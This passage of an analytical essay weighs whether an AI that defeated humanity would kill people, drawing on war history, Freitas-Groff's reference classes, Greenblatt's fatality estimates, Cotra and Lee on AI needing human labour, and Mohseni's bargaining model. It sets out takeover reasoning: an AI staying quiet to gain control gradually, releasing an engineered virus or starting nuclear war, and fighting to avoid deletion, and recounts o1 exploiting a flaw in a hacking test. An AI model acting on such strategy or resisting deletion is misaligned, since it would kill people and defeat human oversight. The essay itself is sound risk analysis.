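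Twentieth-century states sometimes continued killing even when it harmed their own interests. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, around two-thirds of those in Europe, including many it could have put to work when its factories were short of labour. In Rwanda in 1994, the army, militias and ordinary citizens killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, probably most of the country's Tutsi. The killing stopped only when the Allied armies defeated Germany and a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated the Rwandan government.

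When people have tried to exterminate a group, outsiders have often had to stop them. This is the most worrying part of the historical record for a war with AI, because if an AI were fighting all of humanity, no human army could come from outside to help. Other AI systems might help, but only if they had some reason to prefer that people survived.

### How the Second World War ended

The defeat of Germany and Japan is the best evidence that a war can be fought until one side surrenders completely without becoming a war of extermination. In January 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. He added that this meant destroying the ideas that had led the enemy countries to conquer others, not destroying the enemy populations.

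The Allies still killed enormous numbers of civilians. British and American bombers burned German and Japanese cities, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the end of the war, Germany had lost nearly 10% of its people and Japan about 4%. But the mass bombing stopped once each country surrendered, although neither could have done much to resist more of it. The occupiers sent food to both countries, and within about ten years the United States had made allies of Japan and West Germany.

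The Allies got what they wanted from Germany and Japan by disarming them and changing their governments. The Americans also came to want both populations on their side against the Soviet Union. An AI with rivals might similarly find a defeated humanity useful, but one that controlled everything would not have this reason to spare people.

Germany had fought a very different war in the east. Its planners expected tens of millions of people to starve so that Germany could take Soviet food and land. About three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity, most in the first year. Germany treated later prisoners somewhat less murderously, mainly because it had begun to need their labour. So in the same war, defeated people could face occupation or starvation, depending on what the winner wanted from their country.

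### Which reasons for stopping would apply to an AI

The oldest reason for sparing the defeated is that they can still pay taxes, grow food, serve as soldiers or work as slaves. An AI would have the same reason to spare people while it relied on human labour, but that reason would weaken as machines took over the work. It also protects people poorly, since a victor that values them only for their labour needs only enough of them to do the work and has no reason to treat them well.

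Surrender lets a victor win without killing everyone who could resist. When Japan's emperor told his forces to stop fighting, several million soldiers laid down their arms within weeks. Nobody could give such an order to all of humanity, but an AI could accept the surrender of one country or city at a time. It could also watch disarmed people through cameras, phones and drones, with far less effort than a human army needs. An AI that fought only for its own safety would therefore have even less need to kill its captives than human occupiers have. Persuading people to surrender would be difficult, because they would have to trust the victor not to turn on them once they had disarmed, as Rome did when it destroyed Carthage.

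Fear of retaliation also restrains armies. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield, partly because each expected the other to respond with gas. Human victors also have to consider other countries and the next war, in which their own soldiers might become prisoners. An AI would have reason to fear retaliation only while people could still hurt it.

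Killing also places burdens on the killer. *What Determines the Duration of War* (Briffa, 2014) compared wars between states with fights between animals. Wars last longer when the loser is more powerful and also when the winner is. Briffa concludes that wars end through attrition, as losses build up, and finds no support for the idea that the two sides settle by comparing their strength. An AI would face this pressure if it kept losing chips and power stations, but its machines would not desert, grieve or vote for peace. Human extermination campaigns have also needed many thousands of willing people, and some people refused to take part or hid the victims. An AI with its own robots would not need their cooperation. It would still have to spend time and resources finding the last survivors, and this burden probably carries over to an AI better than any other.

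Victors and losers have often shared norms as well, such as a religion or laws of war. These norms have protected people unevenly. European armies, for example, often treated colonised peoples in ways they would not have treated one another. Braumoeller argues that peace depends less on general human progress than on international orders, the arrangements by which groups of states manage their relations, such as the Concert of Europe after Napoleon's defeat. An AI would not belong to any such order unless people and AI systems built one that included it. It might not follow human norms even if it knew them well.

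Finally, human victors have to live on the same planet as the people they defeat. The Romans wanted farmland they could use, and any army that poisoned the air everywhere would kill its own soldiers and their families. This restraint barely applies to an AI, which does not need crops, clean water or breathable air. An AI that relied on human workers would need these things indirectly, but only for as long as it needed the workers.

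### Whether people facing AI would be more like animals than a defeated nation

Some people think human wars are the wrong comparison. Forecasters often estimate the chance of a new event by starting from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. If an AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, the relevant class would be what happened to other species when humans arrived. Mammoths, for example, could not negotiate with the people who hunted them or surrender to them.

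Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people at most kinds of mental work). For each, he estimates how often something comparable to human extinction occurs, how large a share of resources or influence the newcomer gains, or both. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

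| Reference class | Extinction or nearest equivalent | Share of resources or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Earlier major inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | no estimate |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | 20% |

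His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes, with averages from 0.03 to 4 percent. His estimates of AI control over the resources people now have range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. He presents these as starting points to adjust using other arguments, and he gives the most weight to the species class.

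Some of the figures are weaker than they look. No invention has ever killed everyone, so the 3.9 percent comes from a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n inventions that have not killed everyone, the formula gives 0.5/(n + 1). Counting seven threatening inventions gives about 6 percent, and counting eighty gives 0.6 percent. The average for AI's future share of the economy must contain an error, because it is below 34.3 percent, the lowest estimate in its class.

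The species class matters most for this dispute, and its result depends on how much AI would resemble humans in particular. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out within tens of thousands of years of humans arriving. If an AI would affect people as people affected these animals, the outlook is terrible. But Freitas-Groff also asks what a typical intelligent species does. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so he divides the 50 percent by eight, which gives about 6 percent. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent.

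This division is hard to justify for an AI that could defeat humanity in a war. Gorillas and chimpanzees don't take over the world, so an AI able to do so would already resemble humans in the way that matters most. But the undivided figure is also flawed, because people are far more numerous and widespread than mammoths were, and they can make plans, threats and offers. The species that died out were also not a random sample, since large, slow-breeding animals are easy to wipe out.

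Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into their lands, but researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and interbreeding each contributed. Their disappearance is therefore not a clear case of extermination. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that any cause of human extinction would have to be either historically very improbable or unprecedented, so no set of past cases can be a very close comparison.

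People have driven many species to extinction, seldom on purpose, by hunting them for food, clearing their habitat and bringing in rats and cats. An indifferent AI could harm people in the same way, and the usual reasons for ending a war would not help, because the AI would not be fighting one. The history of human wars is therefore a better guide than the history of animal extinctions only while people can still hurt or help the AI.

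Freitas-Groff considers the large gap between control and extinction a distinctive result of his study. In his fifty-year averages, the figure for control is four times the figure for extinction by one method of averaging and about 800 times by another. The figures measure different things, since the first is mostly a share of resources and the second is the chance that everyone dies. His idea of control also includes AI that makes people better off, so it is much broader than a hostile takeover. But the gap matches what people have done to other animals. People have taken over much of the land, while most mammal species survive, many in reduced numbers. Gorillas have lost much of their habitat to people and could not win it back by force, but they still exist partly because some people care enough to protect them.

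## Whether an AI opponent would care if humans survived

People might survive a defeat by AI for the same reason that gorillas partly owe their survival to people, which is that some of the victors care about them. Some researchers expect a victorious AI to care nothing for people and to kill them all. Others think that even very slight concern would probably save most of them. Both views are mainly about what happens after an AI has won. Concern that would protect people then might do little for them during the war.

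### Hostility, indifference and concern

An AI might go to war with people over computers, land or an off-switch without hating them or having any preference about whether they survive. The table lists four attitudes it could have.

| The AI's attitude | During a war | After winning |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility: it wants people dead for its own reasons | It kills people even when this doesn't help it win | It hunts down the survivors |
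| Indifference: human lives count for nothing | It kills as many people as helps it win | It kills people if they, or the things they live on, are useful or in the way |
| Slight concern: it would give up a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive | It acts much like an indifferent AI | It spares people if this takes very little |
| Strong concern: human survival is one of its main aims | It accepts a lower chance of winning in order to spare people | It keeps people alive, though not necessarily free |

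A simple calculation shows why slight concern would hardly matter during a war. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as a share c of everything it would own after winning, and killing everyone would raise its chance of winning by Δ. It would then spare people only if

c > Δ.

An AI that would give up at most a billionth of its future resources to keep people alive would kill everyone if doing so raised its chance of winning the war by more than one in a billion. To turn down a gain of five percentage points, it would have to value human survival at more than a twentieth of those resources. Once it had won, killing people would no longer improve its chances, and a billionth of its resources might be enough to cover what it would lose by sparing them.

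An indifferent AI would consider the damage a nuclear war would do to its own power stations and factories, but not the famine from nuclear winter. An AI that cared slightly about humans would make nearly the same choice if a nuclear war improved its chances.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

The best-known case for extinction is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, care about human beings, and that one built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

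Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could kill people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, and people depend on energy and matter that the AI could use for something else. It could burn plants and animals as fuel. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and Earth would freeze in the dark. The book's companion website adds, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, that the oceans could cool the AI's computers and the planet's rock could become probes to other stars. Leaving these things alone would delay an AI that started on Earth, and the most distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach in the meantime.

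One argument that an AI would spare humans is that the solar system is enormous and Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers that this is like expecting Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, to give you $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to. Eight billion people's bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total. That is roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food takes much more. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the sugar needed to keep the nearest anthill well fed, which hardly anyone provides.

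This is a good answer to the claim that people would be safe just because space is big. But it assumes the AI would always want more. An AI with a modest goal might use a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky replies that a company would see such a system as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also thinks an AI with a hundred different wants would keep taking energy if even one of them could always be satisfied a little better with more.

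His evidence that training makes AI persistent comes from a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a second mistake in the test's set-up, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret text the model was meant to steal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were similarly persistent. But an AI can pursue a small goal persistently, and neither case shows a desire for unlimited resources. The o1 model was trying to get one piece of text.

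Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people, even if their resources were worthless to it. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. That seems doubtful for an AI with complete control. One commenter on his post points out that several AI guards per person would not use much more energy than the people themselves. An AI still struggling for control might not be able to spare the guards.

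### How little it would take to spare people

Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of this argument but not its conclusion. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he agrees that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of building industry. But he thinks they would probably have some reason to spare them. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent, and that on average about 50 percent of the people now alive would die. He describes the notes as "pretty low-effort" and the subject as very speculative. The notes are useful mainly because he gives a number for each step, so readers can see which steps his critics reject.

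Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for an AI of sparing people is delay. An AI that had already won could build factories at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue, even if its later work boiled the oceans. He expects the pause to last less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The delay would put some galaxies out of the AI's reach, but they would probably amount to less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually have.

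Keeping Earth itself habitable would take longer. In the discussion under the notes, Greenblatt estimates this delay at less than three years and probably less than one, which he still counts as about a billionth. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take only a trillionth. So even if an AI cared slightly about people and kept them alive, they might live in shelters on a ruined planet.

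Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had earlier made a similar estimate in a reply to Soares. He guessed that killing people would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. A trillionth of what humanity has to spend is about $100 a year, and he thinks most human societies would pay far more than that for many goals, including treating fictional characters well. He argues that an AI would lose so little by sparing people that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

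Greenblatt puts the chance that a victorious AI would have at least slight concern for people at about 85 percent. He allows a 20 percent chance that slight concern would fail to save them. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay would matter to it. Several AI systems might be racing for resources, so any that paused to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might never get around to something it cared about so little, as often happens with people and organisations. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a chance of about 70 percent that an AI would have slight concern and that this would be enough to save people.

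He improves these odds a little for two reasons. He thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the AI would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources, and some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

The race between AI systems may deserve more weight than he gives it. Christiano considers conflict among powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would matter little to a single AI with the whole future ahead of it, but an AI with rivals could lose a large share of the resources to them in that time. If a coalition of AI systems defeated humanity and then fought each other, people might die in the second war even though every system would have preferred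 to save them.

### Whether an AI would have the right kind of concern

Critics mostly dispute the 85 percent. Some of an AI's concern for human survival might come from training, because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this might leave an AI valuing humanity about as much as people would value a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People might give the octopuses no say in running the world, but they probably wouldn't want them to go extinct.

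But Greenblatt relies more on a stranger possibility, that other powerful beings would reward an AI for keeping people alive. The AI might one day meet aliens who cared about humans and had something to offer in return. It might also take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants, because each expects the other to reason in the same way. In reply to a commenter, he guessed that 60 percent of his confidence depended on trade and 40 percent on the AI's own kindness, but added that he didn't really know.

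This is a weak basis for predicting that people would survive, since nobody knows whether such aliens exist or what they would want. One reader of the notes put the total chance that an AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He put about 1 percent on concern that came from training and 5 to 10 percent on aliens. If 15 percent replaced the 85 percent estimate, slight concern would be present and sufficient in only about 12 percent of takeovers (0.15 × 0.80), which would remove most of the basis for Greenblatt's optimism. Soares is also sceptical about trade with aliens. He expects that an AI would more likely store copies of people to sell later, and that most people would call this death.

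Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI could care about people in the wrong way. Their companion page *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* imagines an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences would probably distort this one. Even people who love nature might remove parasites and disease-carrying mosquitoes if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might want to edit people too. It could also interpret the preference in ways nobody intended. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die, hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for them.

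These examples are a stronger argument against a good future than against human survival. People held to the values of the 2020s would still be alive, as would people whom the AI nudged towards its own odd tastes. Soares told Greenblatt that rogue superintelligence would at best reduce people to something like zoo animals. Humans would survive in that case too, though he and Greenblatt agree that it would be terrible.

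A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a more basic problem. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you buy only peaches rather than spending one percent of your fruit money on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, and still give up nothing to keep them alive. If saving Earth meant losing one galaxy in a billion, the AI would give up about a hundred billion stars, and it might well prefer to keep the stars.

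Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, in which an AI would give up perhaps a billionth of what it had, however much that was. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not spare anyone. But he said that people don't think like that, and that even someone trying to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this way of caring was natural for humans but a poor description of AI systems trained by rewarding success.

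Greenblatt's reply clarifies his meaning, but it doesn't show that an AI would probably have this kind of concern. His only example is human beings, who evolved in small groups that had to live together. The commenter has no example of a superintelligence either. The history of wars can't settle this, because human victors always had other reasons to stop killing besides a slight concern for strangers. A probability of 85 percent seems too high on this evidence, and one near zero is just as hard to justify.

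Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In a comment in the same discussion, he put the chance that an AI would care enough on its own account, without any trade, at about 35 percent. He also raised his estimates of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, from 25 to 35 percent, and that it would cause something close to extinction, from 15 to 25 percent. He said the change came partly from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

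### How the estimate adds up

Greenblatt counts extinction only if every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. But he defines death broadly, and would count everyone as dead if an AI rewired their brains without their consent to make them approve of it. His figures therefore include some outcomes in which people are still biologically alive.

Besides industrial expansion, Greenblatt considers two other ways people might die. One is that the AI might actively want to kill them or do something equally bad to them. It could develop strong preferences about people because they feature so heavily in its training, or some other power could reward it for threatening them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely. A training accident could produce such a preference, but he expects that most AI systems, after reflecting on their goals, would care about something less specific than the condition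 of the people now alive. He gives an 8 percent chance that an AI kills many people because it wants to, and a 4 percent chance that it kills everyone for that reason.

People might also die in the takeover itself, because killing them helps the AI gain or keep power. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

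| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover | When it would mostly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | After the AI has won |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | At any time, most easily after it has won |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | While the AI is gaining or securing power |

The last row applies only to the 85 percent of cases not already decided by industrial expansion, so it adds about 4 percentage points. This brings the total to about 23 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25.

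In the remaining 75 percent of takeovers, at least some people survive, but he estimates that about 35 percent of the population still dies. His other numbers support this fairly well. Where expansion does not kill everyone, it still kills about one person in six on average. Where the takeover does not kill everyone, it kills about one in five, and a wish to kill accounts for a few percent more. If these causes act independently, they kill about 37 percent of people between them. Expected deaths are then

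0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of humanity. If his later figure of 25 percent replaced the 15 percent for expansion, and the other figures stayed the same, the chance of extinction would rise to about one in three.

These numbers assume that the AI wins, and they include takeovers without a war, so they don't give the chance that a war with AI would end in extinction. Most of the extinction risk comes from what the AI does once it is in control. The takeover itself accounts for only about 4 of the 23 percentage points, though it would kill around two billion people on average. On Greenblatt's estimate, a war with AI therefore looks likely to be catastrophic, but much less likely to kill everyone before it ends.

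### Killing people in order to win

Slight concern for human survival does least to prevent the deaths that most resemble deaths in war. Greenblatt says that very small amounts of concern are unlikely to reduce these deaths much, though an AI that held human survival among its top priorities might kill far fewer people. He counts concern as large if the AI would devote at least a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive, but even that may be too little to help during a war. By the earlier calculation, an AI at that threshold would kill everyone if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

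Greenblatt expects more deaths when the AI is weaker, because a weak AI would find it harder to become nearly certain of victory without killing people. After a partial victory, it might also kill most of the survivors because they could still threaten it. If there were many rogue AI systems, at least one would be more likely to be in a position to gain from mass death, which it could cause by releasing a disease, for instance. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, even if humans stayed in control for years afterwards.

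An AI that had to fight a war would still be in the middle range of power, where it has the most reason to kill people. But its limited power would also make it harder for it to kill everyone. So a weaker AI makes a higher death toll more likely, but it isn't clear that it also makes extinction more likely.

Killing can also make victory harder. Greenblatt points out that an AI may need human allies for a time, and mass killing would turn people against it. In the discussion of his notes, he compares a takeover to a military coup, which often kills surprisingly few people because the plotters do better if they avoid provoking resistance. Some commenters answered that coup leaders hold back because they want people to rule over and trade with, and an AI might not want to do either. One of them thought a weak AI would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to do without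 people, to stop anyone from launching missiles or building a rival AI. Another worried that it might start a nuclear war between human states for the same purpose.

Greenblatt replied that an AI could often do better by waiting. Early mass killing would make the outcome less predictable and might provoke a stronger response, while an AI that kept quiet could gain control gradually. Once it was strong enough to kill everyone without endangering itself, it would have little need to do so. He also asked whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30 percent. This is the most important question for extinction, because killing the last farmers, herders and islanders would add very little to an AI's chance of winning.

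An AI indifferent to human survival might kill survivors who were no longer a threat, even if it gained very little. But while the war lasted, searching for them would divert machines from fighting people who were still dangerous.

### Whether nearly everyone would live or nearly everyone would die

An average of 50 percent can give the false impression that about half of humanity would die. That may be one of the least likely outcomes. For billions to die as a side effect of industry while the rest survived, an AI would have to care enough about people to take power without much killing, but not enough to protect them from its factories. If the oceans began to boil, people would attack the AI with whatever they had left, and either they would stop it or it would have a reason to kill them all.

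Human defences might also fail all at once. Armies, hospitals, power grids and food supplies each protect many people while they work, but they depend on one another. An AI that couldn't overcome these defences might kill relatively few people, while one that could might be able to kill almost everyone.

If this were entirely right, and every takeover killed either nobody or everybody, Greenblatt's average death toll of 50 percent would require a 50 percent chance of extinction, twice his estimate. But the same reasoning could also lower the average, if most takeovers killed very few people.

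The argument is more convincing about a collapse than about extinction. The peoples of Germany, Japan and Paraguay all survived the failure of their defences. An AI facing a desperate revolt would also not have to exterminate people if it could disarm or confine them, and Greenblatt's account of industrial expansion assumes an AI that already has that much power. A less powerful AI might face serious resistance from people it could not easily kill or control. Concern alone would give it little reason to be merciful, but it might have to keep many people alive if it needed their work.

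## Whether an AI at war would still need people

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI would soon stop working if it killed everyone today. The group was replying to Yudkowsky's warning that people who lost a conflict with a powerful AI might all drop dead in the same second. The AI's chips run on electricity from a grid, and people operate the power stations and make replacement parts. The chips last only about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and each step depends on a few companies in different countries. Much of what their engineers know isn't written down, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

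Unlike slight concern for people, a need for their work would give an AI reason to spare them during the war as well as after it, even if it cared nothing for human lives. But an AI could need people and still let most of them die. Ajeya Cotra of METR guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be only about one percent of humanity, though the true number is probably higher because those workers would need farmers, doctors and builders.

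### Whether an AI could prepare in secret

A clever enough AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain. AI Impacts accepts this, but thinks an AI would be risking its future if it relied on untested skills. If it practised first, people would probably notice, because an AI that runs a chip factory is much easier to spot than one that lies about its goals. The AI could also force or persuade existing workers to carry on until it had learned their jobs. But it would need cooperation from people all over the world, which would be harder to get than cooperation from a small group it had picked.

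The point about practice is weaker than it looks because an AI may not have to learn in secret. Chip companies would pay for systems that could run their factories, so an AI could learn these skills openly on the job. One reader also complained that AI Impacts had not looked for ways an AI could solve the problems. For example, an AI could run a tenth of its chips at a time and store the rest. A stock that would last six years in full use might then last sixty, although the AI would still have to replace pumps, batteries and transformers.

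The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI that didn't might destroy itself along with everyone else, as some murderers kill themselves along with their victims. AI Impacts admits this, but points out that such an AI would have less reason to seize power.

### What it would take to replace people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test for when AI could do without people. A "self-sufficient" AI population would have enough chips, factories, power stations and robots to keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Misaligned AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would not survive either. RAND, an American research organisation, also counts survival without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to cause human extinction.

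The robots would have to keep the power on and repair the data centers. To expand, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations. Later they would need to replace materials that ran out and cope with their own pollution and solar storms. Cotra thinks AI might be able to do all this within five years, and more likely than not will be able to within ten.

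In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate this forecast. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance of coming true within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Companies now make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is of little use. Lee once saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere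 soon. Six years later, they are more common but still far from everywhere.

Even good robots would take time to build. If factories made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would pass a total of one million in the seventh year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. This roughly matches Lee's guess that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Cotra's ten years would be enough if a few million robots could do the work, or if production grew faster. She also thinks a very intelligent AI might invent tiny self-copying machines and not need humanoid robots.

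Lee suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. He says most routine work in chip factories is probably automated already, and the remaining workers fix what goes wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do this work because a shortage of chips makes it valuable, and that more capable systems will get better at learning by trial and error. Neither has measured how much of the work still needs people. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track that share over time.

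An AI might be able to control the world well before it could do without people. Lee can imagine one that makes all the important decisions while workers wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace the workers, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. He also thinks the AI would need tens of millions of workers, because the work is so spread out. A mine in Chile, for instance, needs someone in Chile. Cotra worries more about the point when an AI needs only a few thousand people, since it might find that many volunteers or force that many to obey. Its need for people would then protect hardly anyone, though it would still give the AI a reason to prevent complete extinction.

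People would probably help build the robots that replaced them. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of an interview, reports that Cotra expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. AI could then use human labour to build robots, and within another year or two the robots might run the chip factories and mines and do the repairs.

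In a war, people might try to stop this. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* warns that people could see an ordinary robot industry and attack it before it was finished. The paper describes a scenario in which an AI secretly controls one country, builds much of this industry underground and finishes in about a year, although the industry would eventually have to be about as large as the world economy. A year seems far too short given how few robots exist in 2026. An AI would more likely wait for companies to build most of the industry in peacetime, when nobody would think of bombing it.

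### What a nuclear war would do to the AI

In Cotra's test, a plague kills everyone but leaves the machines intact. A nuclear war would also wreck machines, so an AI that could survive the plague might not survive the war.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging currents through power lines and electronics. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. Nobody knows how much of a modern grid such a pulse would disable. An AI could shield its data centres with metal enclosures and surge filters, but protecting every power line and substation that supplied them would be much harder.

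Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days. Large transformers often take more than a year to replace, even in peacetime. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A few warheads could therefore stop production of the best chips for years. Lee's guess of decades assumed that the machines would survive and that billions of people could help. After a nuclear war, an AI might have neither, and its existing chips would be wearing out.

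Smoke in the upper atmosphere would also block sunlight. Solar panels supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, so losing solar power alone would not shut down most data centres. But an AI that had switched to solar power would need about twice as many panels if the light fell by half. Gas and coal stations would still work in the dark if someone delivered the fuel. Nuclear reactors can usually run for 18 months or more before refuelling, but they also need staff and a working grid.

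This damage matters even to an AI that doesn't care how many people die. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of winning a conventional war, and winning a nuclear war would leave it with only 70 percent of what it would own after winning a conventional one. It would gain from a nuclear war only if that raised its chance of winning above about 86 percent, because 0.86 × 0.7 is about 0.6. If a nuclear war would leave it with only half, it would do better to fight a conventional war even if nuclear weapons guaranteed victory.

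A very patient AI might not mind losing half its factories for ten years, since it could rebuild them and use them for the rest of the future. But it would have to take seriously any risk of never recovering. A 30 percent chance of that would count as much as losing 30 percent of everything. So a nuclear war looks like a terrible gamble for an AI that still depends on today's grids and chip factories, and less of one for an AI with protected power stations and chip factories far from likely targets. An AI that expected people to delete it anyway would have much less to lose, and might take the risk even if it was badly prepared.

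### How much an AI would give up to keep people working

Even an AI that needed people would want to give them as little as it could. Mohseni uses a simple model to work out when an AI with no concern for people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI.

In the model, people and the AI divide resources worth 1. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity it could maintain without people. People need at least a share x̄ to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. They need a share x_h to be as well off as before AI.

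If the AI takes everything, its output is θ. If it leaves people a share x that is at least x̄, its output is 1 − x. It therefore gains from cooperation only if 1 − x is greater than θ, while people gain only if x is greater than x_h. A share that is good for both exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

AI could make people easier to satisfy by helping them use resources better. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, x_h is 1/m if AI makes resources m times as productive in human hands. If AI makes them five times as productive, people need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as before, so x_h is 0.2. If x̄ is 0.1, the AI's independence must then stay below 0.8 for both sides to benefit.

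| AI's independence | What an AI with no concern for people would do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | It could gain from a deal that leaves people better off than before AI |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | It would gain by keeping people working, but only on terms that leave them worse off than before AI |
| Above 0.9 | It would produce more by taking everything |

The condition does not include the AI's overall capability. A highly capable AI that still relied on human engineers would gain the same fraction of its output from keeping them as a weaker AI would. Greater capability could still weaken people's position indirectly. Mohseni assumes, without proof, that a more capable AI would also be more independent, have more bargaining power and leave people worse off if talks failed.

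Below 0.8, people could get a good deal, but this is not certain. If the AI were a strong enough bargainer, it might give them only the 0.1 they needed to keep working. By Mohseni's formula, their welfare would then be about 62 percent of its level before AI, and they would accept this if fighting would leave them even worse off. If several groups of people could each supply what the AI needed, they could also undercut one another. The AI could then choose the group that asked for least, and no group would get more than it could expect without a deal.

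Mohseni tests whether people would be as well off as before AI, which is a stricter test than whether they would survive. In the middle row of the table, people are worse off than before AI, but the AI still has a reason to keep them alive and working. So people may survive even when his model shows that a good relationship has ended. The model also treats humanity as one party, so it can't show how many people the AI would keep alive.

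People could still have some power over a fully independent AI if they were able to damage it. The AI would give up a share of its potential output to avoid a fight only if that share was smaller than the share people could destroy. To be as well off as before in this example, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. If they could live on 2 percent, being able to destroy slightly more than that might keep them alive. But an AI with a fast-growing economy could soon make even that threat hard to carry out.

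A nuclear war could make an AI need people again. An AI with an independence of 0.95 before the war might depend on human repair crews once its robot factories were destroyed. This would give it a reason to protect the survivors, provided it could feed them. The risk of becoming dependent on people might also deter it from starting the war.

### Whether trade could prevent the war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that governments give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't people and have goals of their own. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. The developer can delete it or break any promise made to it, so a misaligned AI has little to lose by fighting.

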